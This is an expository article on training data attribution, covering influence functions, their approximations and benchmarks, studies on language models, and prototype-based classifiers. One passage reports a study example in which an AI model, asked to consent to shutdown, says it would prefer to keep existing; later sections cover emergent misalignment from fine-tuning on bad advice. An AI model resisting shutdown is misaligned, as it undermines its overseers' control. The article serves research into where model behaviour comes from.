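Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by giving one example z a little extra weight ε. Training then minimises

(1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L is the loss on one example and n is the number of examples. Before the change, the parameters sit at the minimum of the average loss, where its gradient is zero. The extra weight adds a gradient of ε∇L(z, θ), which pushes the parameters away from that point. They settle where the gradient of the average loss has grown enough to cancel the push.

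The Hessian H says how fast that gradient grows, since moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes it by about HΔ. Setting HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) to zero gives

Δ = −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by ∇f, the gradient of the output f with respect to the parameters, gives the estimated effect of the deletion on that output:

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

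Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples. The parameters can move a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because even a small move there makes the model worse on the other examples. To show that the inverse Hessian matters, Koh and Liang left it out for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them were harmful.

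### Deleting each of the four borrowers

If we halve the loan model's squared residuals and average them over the four borrowers, the best parameters stay the same and the Hessian becomes the identity matrix. Multiplying by its inverse changes nothing, so only the two gradients are left.

Borrower B has an income of 1, a debt of 1 and a residual of −1. The gradient of B's loss is minus the residual times B's inputs, with a 1 appended to the inputs for the constant, which gives (1, 1, 1). The gradient of the applicant's score is (1, 0.5, 1). Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products gives 2.5, and dividing by the four borrowers gives +0.625. The table compares the estimates with the results of retraining.

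| Deleted borrower | Estimated change in score | Actual change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.125 | −0.5 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| B | +0.625 | +2.5 | 6.5 | Approve |
| C | −0.125 | −0.5 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| D | −0.375 | −1.5 | 2.5 | Refuse |

The estimates rank the borrowers correctly, but each is only a quarter of the true effect. Retraining without B gives the formula 6 + 3 × income − debt, under which the applicant scores 6.5 and gets the loan. The influence function predicts a score of only 4.625, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that no single record decided the outcome.

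The error arises because the formula uses the curvature from all four borrowers, including B, whose record no longer resists the change once it is deleted. An example's leverage is the share of the resistance that comes from the example itself, which here is 0.75 for each borrower. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 0.75 gives the exact answer. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies this correction more generally. In tests on five datasets of images, sounds and emails, ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of deleting examples, while the rescaled version came close to the results of retraining.

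The leverages in a least-squares model add up to the number of parameters, so with three parameters and 10,000 borrowers, the average leverage would be 0.0003 and the correction negligible. But an unusual borrower could have high leverage, and when leverages differ, the uncorrected ranking can be wrong too.

The figure of +0.625 is also exactly how much retraining would raise the applicant's score if B's recorded score had been 5, as the formula predicts, instead of 4. An auditor who suspects that a label is wrong may care more about this than about the effect of deleting B.

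### Approximating the Hessian

The loan model's Hessian has nine entries. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 billion billion. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that even the gradient for one training example takes up 16 GB at that size. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. Multiplying the Hessian for one example by a list of numbers takes about as much computation as a gradient, so they use repeated multiplications to find H⁻¹∇f for the output in question. Each training example then needs only one more gradient and a multiplication.

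A neural network's Hessian may have no inverse, because the loss can be completely flat in some directions. The loss can also curve downwards in others if training stopped before reaching a minimum. Analysts therefore usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature, and add a small number λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. On the loan model, a λ of 0.1 would divide every estimate by 1.1. When the curvature is uneven, damping shrinks the contributions from flat directions most, so it can change the ranking of training examples. A common choice for λ is a tenth of the average curvature.

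EK-FAC makes the Gauss-Newton matrix manageable by treating each layer of the network separately, which ignores interactions between parameters in different layers. It builds each layer's part from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the curvature along each of the resulting directions. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has layers with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. The full matrix for one such layer has 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 10 million between them. The analyst still has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of questions or use a great deal of storage to keep them.

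Gradient projection reduces that storage. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The analyst computes these lists once and reuses them for every later question. LoGRA, a later method, projects each layer's inputs and outputs separately, so the random matrices take less memory.

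*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected gradients further by storing each as a product of smaller matrices. Heo and colleagues use the training gradients to choose the directions to project onto, and keep little more than a plus or minus sign for each direction. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cuts the storage per example from 62 GB to about 116 KB.

### Following the training run

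TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not use the Hessian. It multiplies the gradient for a training example by the gradient for the output at several saved checkpoints, then sums the results, weighted by the training step size. The sum approximates how much the example changed the output during training. The analyst needs the checkpoints and a gradient for every example at each one.

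The loan model shows how this differs from a leave-one-out effect. Training started with all parameters at zero, which gave the applicant a score of 0. B's record raised her score by 2 in the first step, had no effect in the second because B's residual was exactly zero, and lowered her score by up to half a point in each later step. The sign of B's TracIn total therefore depends on when the lender stopped training. The total is +2 after two steps and about −1.9 after ten, although the formula barely changes after the third.

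TracIn leaves out the way later steps undo earlier ones. Unrolled differentiation includes it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give an update rule for the estimated effect r of deleting an example on the parameters. If every step uses all the data, it becomes

r(t+1) = (I − ηH) × r(t) + (η/n) × ∇L(z, θ(t))

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and H is the Hessian at step t. The first term keeps whatever is left of the earlier effect, and the second adds the example's latest contribution. On the loan model, each step wipes out 80% of the earlier effect. The estimated effect of deleting B on the applicant's score is −2 after one step, −0.4 after two and +0.32 after three, and it then approaches +0.625, the value from the influence function.

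Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that this agreement holds much more widely. If the step sizes shrink suitably and training converges to a minimum, even if it is one of many, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training.

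Plain unrolling takes a lot of computation because it needs information about the Hessian at every training step. SOURCE, a 2024 method, approximates unrolling from checkpoints. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) computes the derivative exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. One backward pass per output gives a score for every training example. These scores predict the effect of removing data, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the predictions as near-perfect.

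The analyst has to repeat that pass for every new output and be able to reproduce the training run with the same starting parameters and data order. Training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. MAGIC computes the exact effect of a tiny change in weight, so for borrower B it would still give +0.625 instead of +2.5.

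### What the scores estimate in a neural network

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached the only minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) divides the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining results into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which come from treating the effect of deleting an example as linear and from solving for H⁻¹ only approximately. The other three arise because the influence function describes a different experiment from training a new model without the example.

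One of these three comes from the point where training starts. If the lender deletes both A and B, the two remaining records cannot determine three parameters, so many formulas fit C and D perfectly. The applicant scores −0.25 if training starts from zero and 5 if it starts from the present formula. Adding the two influence estimates gives 4.5, which is close to the second score but far from the first. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so the same ambiguity arises even when they are trained on all their data.

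Another part comes from stopping training early. After one step, B's residual was zero, so an influence function computed at that point would give B no influence. Yet leaving B out of that step would have lowered the applicant's score from 3.2 to 1.2. The remaining part comes from damping, which in effect adds a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, the analyst starts from the trained model and looks for parameters that make the loss on the deleted example larger, while keeping the predictions on the training data and the parameters themselves close to what they were. For squared error, this means minimising

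average of ½ × (new prediction − present prediction)² − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − present θ‖²

The researchers deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that recognise handwritten digits. The table gives Spearman correlations between the influence estimates and three measured effects on the test loss. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

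| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, each figure is imprecise, but the estimates clearly track the PBRF much better than they track retraining from scratch. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 with retraining for a small network of 2,616 parameters, but their test was easier because they retrained from the existing parameters and tested only the 100 examples with the largest estimates.

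For some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data, the PBRF may serve as well as retraining, as Bae and colleagues argue. But it does not support a claim that an applicant would have received a loan if the lender had never held a certain record. An auditor who wants to make that claim should delete the record and retrain the model, at least for the few records with the highest influence scores.

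### Random variation between training runs

Retraining a neural network on the same data usually gives a slightly different model, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as drawing one model from a distribution, and ask how deleting an example changes that distribution. They attribute the poor match between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining largely to noise, since deleting one example among thousands shifts the distribution very little.

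Suppose an applicant's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting a training record lowers the average score by 0.01. Comparing one run with the record and one without it would reveal almost nothing about the record's effect. The lender would need about 800 independent runs of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the effect. Using the same starting parameters and data order with and without the record can reduce this number considerably.

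Deleting a training example can also change the spread of the results. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A lender could have a record whose removal hardly affects an applicant's average score but makes her approval depend more on chance, and influence scores based on averages would miss this effect.

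MAGIC removes the randomness by fixing the starting parameters and data order, so it explains the one model that run produced. This suits auditing a decision that model has already made. The average over many runs is more useful to a lender deciding which records to keep for future training.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often test attribution methods by deleting many examples at once, which produces effects large enough to measure. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), takes three steps:

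1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and record its output for the case in question.
2. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many cases.

The LDS measures only whether the estimates rank the subsets in the right order. For the loan applicant and the four possible subsets of three borrowers, influence functions have a perfect LDS of 1, even though their estimates are a quarter of the true size and fail to identify the one deletion that reverses the decision.

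Li and colleagues computed the LDS for GPT-2 small with 232,585 training sequences from Wikipedia. They drew 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and trained five models on each to reduce noise. GradDot multiplies projected gradients without using curvature, much like TracIn with a single checkpoint. RepSim compares the network's internal representations of the two texts instead of gradients.

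| Method | LDS | Stored for the training examples | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small | 0.14 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 seconds |
| GradDot | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| RepSim | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

The gap between LoGRA and GradDot shows how much the curvature contributes, since both store the same amount of data. EK-FAC is the most accurate but takes hours because it recomputes the training gradients. An auditor with a handful of disputed outputs might accept that wait, whereas a developer who asks new questions every day would probably prefer to store the gradients. (The times leave out preparation, which took 7 hours for EK-FAC, 6 for the large version of LoRIF and 37 minutes for LoGRA.)

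Retraining larger models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so researchers use substitutes for the LDS. Heo and colleagues measure how closely the compressed scores reproduce EK-FAC's ranking. Li and colleagues train the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and check whether the output in question becomes more likely. On GPT-2, both substitutes agreed well with the LDS, except for RepSim in Li and colleagues' test. It is unknown whether they agree as well for models hundreds of times larger.

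### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 training runs

Deleting half the data is very different from deleting one example, so Li and colleagues also tested single deletions. They took 1,024 training sequences and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50 chosen sequences, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order. They then averaged each deletion's effect over the seeds and compared the results with the influence scores for 487 test passages.

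The mean Spearman correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). These figures are well above the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch, though the models and data also differ. The scores therefore partly predict the effects of single deletions, but with a correlation of about 0.4 they still rank many pairs of examples in the wrong order. Some of these errors may come from noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds. The confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test passages, so a different set of 50 deletions could give results outside them.

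The top of the ranking may be more useful than the overall correlation suggests. In a separate experiment on the full training set, Li and colleagues deleted the 128 highest-ranked examples (about 0.06% of the data) for each of ten passages and retrained the model with three seeds. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Perplexity on those passages rose by an average of 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGRA's. Deleting the 128 lowest-ranked examples lowered perplexity by less than 0.1.

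## Using influence functions on language models

The GPT-2 model in those deletion tests was small enough to train thousands of times. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) had already applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence studies had 300 million.

In one example from Grosse and colleagues, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to a shutdown, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew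 to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. They concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that such role-playing comes from imitating similar passages rather than from sophisticated planning.

The researchers compared their estimates with the PBRF, not with retraining, so nobody knows whether a model trained without the science-fiction scene would have agreed to the shutdown. The assistant had also been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset), but the influence calculation covered only the original training.

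### Choosing the query, the quantity and the candidate texts

Grosse and colleagues' query consists of a prompt and the model's completion, and the quantity to explain is

f(θ) = log p(completion | prompt)

A text has positive influence if adding it to the training data would make the completion more likely. Texts had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For example, if the prompt asks for the first US president, a text that names Washington before mentioning the office has little influence.

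This quantity depends on every word of the completion, so it also reflects style. An analyst who cares about one property can use a contrast instead, such as log p("The boy hurt himself") − log p("The boy hurt herself"). Any influence that supports both sentences equally cancels out. For a behaviour that can take many forms, the analyst can average over a few hundred queries.

Using the standard training loss can also cause attribution methods to miss relevant texts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%.

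Part of the problem is that the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token (a word or piece of a word). Once the model predicts the key word of a fact with 99% confidence, the factor is only 0.01, and the document's less predictable filler words dominate its score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the loss −log[p/(1 − p)], and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

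The last choice is which texts to score. Computing a gradient for every text in the original training data would take about as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues sometimes scored only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this excludes influential texts that use different words. They also searched unfiltered texts, computing each training gradient once and using it for dozens of queries. This search covered only a fraction of the data, so they may have missed more influential texts. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to score in full.

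### Stating a fact, resembling an output and causing it

Suppose a model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. One training text, "Poland's parliament meets in the capital, Warsaw", states this fact, while another, "Prague is the capital of the Czech Republic", only resembles the answer. Either text could have caused the answer, meaning that a model trained without that text would be less likely to give it. Or neither may have, because thousands of other texts teach the same fact.

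A person can check the first of these claims by reading the text and the second by comparing the wording. Checking the third requires retraining the model or using an estimation method that has proved reliable when compared with retraining.

Even finding a text that supports an answer is hard to automate. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven search methods placed a supporting text in its top ten for 37.3% of the answers on average. A ranker trained to reject anti-documents reached 52.2%. This kind of ranker suits an auditor who needs a source for a statement, but it doesn't estimate how the model would answer if it had been trained without that source.

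### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact from the training data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find texts that contain what the model learned. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern, they trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences showing it. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mentioned both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and those that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare.

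They then checked whether the removal had worked. At 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with words like "anymore" and "ever" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were much harder to remove. On Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points from 18.8%, and the full model recalled just 52 facts that the reduced model did not. On Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 3.2 points from 20.5%, and the full model recalled 261 facts that the reduced model did not.

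Sindlinger and colleagues used only queries that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. They ranked sentences from a sample of about five million by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten had the target property. They compared this ranking with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

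| Target | Example of the contrast | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
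| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% | Lower |

BM25 got its perfect score on an easy test. The two reflexive sentences differ in one word, so subtracting one from the other leaves only that word to search for, and nearly any sentence containing "himself" shows the pattern. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts, because it leaves only "France" to search for and loses the connection with Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked texts using the correct sentence alone, BM25 did much better on facts.

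Most real audits have no matching wrong answer to subtract. Influence functions performed about as well using the correct sentence alone for facts, question order and "there" sentences, but the contrast with a wrong sentence was essential for the other two grammatical patterns. Among the approximations, K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns, while TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Comparing gradients without any curvature consistently did worst.

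The experiment used one training run per setting and fairly small models, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not that the ten top-ranked sentences mattered more than the rest.

### Indirect evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues found that most top-ranked texts without the target property in the grammar tests were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", since both link a pronoun to the boy. A sentence with a negative but no "anymore" can similarly teach half of a pattern.

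The evidence for facts was more diffuse. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Another few per cent stated the same relation with a different answer, for example by naming the capital of Germany. Single mentions may make a name a more likely answer in general. But 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to how they scaled the gradients, which gives a single mention extra weight in a very short text.

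Retraining can distinguish useful indirect evidence from such artefacts. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained each model without those 60,000 and, for comparison, without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

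Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing the influential ones, so the effect doesn't come from shared vocabulary alone. The effect was also specific to the pattern, since removing the indirect evidence for a different pattern reduced accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. Dai and colleagues tested the models on sentence pairs that they hadn't used in the ranking, which makes this good evidence of causation for large groups of texts. However, the biggest losses were generally on patterns that the models had barely learned.

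### Tracing a trait instead of a particular answer

Ordinary influence functions can give the highest scores to training examples that relate to the wrong aspect of an answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied a fine-tuned model that gave a violent answer about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The training examples ranked as most influential were associated with topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

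Their alternative replaces the log-probability with

f(θ) = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations in one layer of the network for the query x, and v is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". An analyst can find v by training a simple classifier on activations from answers with and without the trait. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, the leading topics became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

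Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets, which covered medical advice, computer code, mathematics and political opinions. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had another language model grade its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, concept influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave a score near 1, while training on only its most influential part gave roughly ten times that.

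The vector filter is a much faster method that scores each training example by v · a(z), without any gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, training on the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on everything, and an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3, a small difference on a 100-point scale. The filter measures only resemblance to a trait, and it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where wrong sums do not resemble evil answers.

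### Which bad examples cause emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong career advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all the bad examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. About 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. To build the query, they sampled ten answers per question and gave misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs, so that features common to both would largely cancel out.

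Removing a random 20% of the training examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each experiment used 12 training runs, so random variation is a less likely explanation. The ranking was also informative between these extremes, because when Paulo and colleagues trained models on successive tenths of the data, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment.

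WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was less useful here. Removing the 20% of examples it scored as most harmful had no significant effect. All the examples were bad advice, so detecting bad advice could not identify the ones that mattered most.

Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for why some examples had more influence than others. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by those properties worked less well than selecting them by influence score. The rankings also transferred poorly between models. On the career and education data, the correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. An auditor should therefore compute influence scores on the audited model itself.

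### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), had much less success with ordinary assistant behaviour. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked for the sources of seven habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, activation-based methods and a language model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Filtering clearly worked better than removing random examples for only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

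The failure to remove "your feelings are valid" is striking because only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase. Most of the seven habits also appeared after fine-tuning on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned them in earlier training, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. If so, no small set of texts in the fine-tuning data is responsible for the habits.

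They also tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless examples, removing half the data each time.

| Ranking used for removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
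| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Reading the examples works best when the harmful ones are easy to recognise and the rest are harmless. Influence functions are more useful when every example looks equally bad, as in the career-advice experiment. In the table, activation shifts removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so finding more risky examples doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

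Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether influential examples are poor targets for changing a model's behaviour or whether deleting them is the wrong intervention. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, and took the top and bottom 2.5%. Across four models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting only their answers, either to decline or to answer, changed the behaviour in the intended direction and by more than rewriting random examples did.

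They repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B for refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. "Influential" means the examples that influence functions predicted would support refusal. Without any change, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench and 0.792 on WJB-Harmful.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random | WJB-Harmful, influential | WJB-Harmful, random |
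|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Doubling the weight of the influential examples should have made the model safer, but both scores fell slightly. Deleting them did less harm than deleting random ones. Rewriting the answers had far larger effects, although the choice of examples made little difference to the WJB-Harmful score when the new answers complied.

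Rewriting to refuse also lowered the score on XSTest, a test for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, but rewriting to comply produced exactly the same drop, so excessive refusal cannot be the full explanation.

A rewritten answer is new training data, so its effect doesn't show that the original answer caused anything. Rewriting can help a developer change a model's behaviour, but it can't replace deletion tests in an audit.

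## Building and checking prototype models

A prototype model predicts by comparing the input with stored examples, whereas influence functions trace a trained model's prediction back to its training examples.

### Prototypes that only summarise a dataset

Some methods pick typical cases from a dataset without building a model on them. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, looks for a small set of cases whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. It measures the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

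MMD² = average k within the data − 2 × average k between data and prototypes + average k within the prototypes

Here k is the similarity of two cases, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 with distance. The last term penalises prototypes that resemble one another.

Suppose k is exp(−d²/4), where d is the straight-line distance, and the analyst wants two prototypes from the four borrowers. Choosing A and B gives 0.22, while choosing A and D gives 0.10. The best choice is therefore A and D or, equally, B and C, because each pair lies at opposite corners of the data. MMD-critic then lists "criticisms", the cases that the prototypes represent worst. An auditor can use the two lists to see which kinds of borrower a dataset contains, but the lists don't explain the refusal, because the lender's formula never uses them.

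### Refusing the loan with two prototypes

Now suppose the lender builds a new model that stores A as its prototype for approval and B as its prototype for refusal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known model of this type, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), for classifying images. Its similarity formula also works on two features:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

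The small number ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The applicant, with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 1, is at a squared distance of 4.25 from A and 0.25 from B, so her similarity is about 0.21 to A and 1.61 to B. With ProtoPNet's starting weights, each class's score is the similarity to its own prototype minus half the similarity to the other. Approval therefore scores −0.59 and refusal scores 1.50, which softmax converts to an 89% probability of refusal.

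"Your application resembles B's much more than A's" accurately describes how this model reached its decision, but it would misdescribe the original refusal, because the fitted line contains no prototypes. The two models also disagree about other applications.

| Application | Income | Debt | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Prototype model | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.61 | Refuse | Refuse |
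| Higher income | 1.5 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.61 | Refuse | Approve |
| Lower debt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Tie | Approve |
| Borrower C | −1 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | Approve | Refuse |

A and B have the same income, so the prototype model approves anyone with below-average debt, whatever they earn. Raising the applicant's income to 1.5 moves her from one side of B to the other, which leaves her similarity to both prototypes unchanged. The model also approves borrower C, whose recorded score of 4 is below the cut-off. The lender could correct this by adding C and D as prototypes for refusal.

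In this small model, an analyst can also see that the applicant is closer to B because of debt. Income adds 0.25 to both squared distances, while debt adds 4 to the squared distance from A and nothing to the squared distance from B. An image network measures distances between lists of unnamed internal numbers, so the same breakdown would mean little to a person. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds an explanation of why the network treats a patch and a prototype as similar.

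### How ProtoPNet classifies and learns

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in three steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one patch.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model computes its similarity to all 49 cells and keeps the highest value.
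3. The last layer multiplies these values by a weight for each species and adds up the results.

The model has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31.

Training starts with the network and the prototypes, while the last layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The loss is

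cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

Cross-entropy penalises wrong classifications. The cluster cost is the squared distance from an image's closest patch to the nearest prototype of the correct species, averaged over the training images. Lowering it gives each image at least one patch that closely matches a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is the same average computed for prototypes of the wrong species, with a minus sign, so lowering it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

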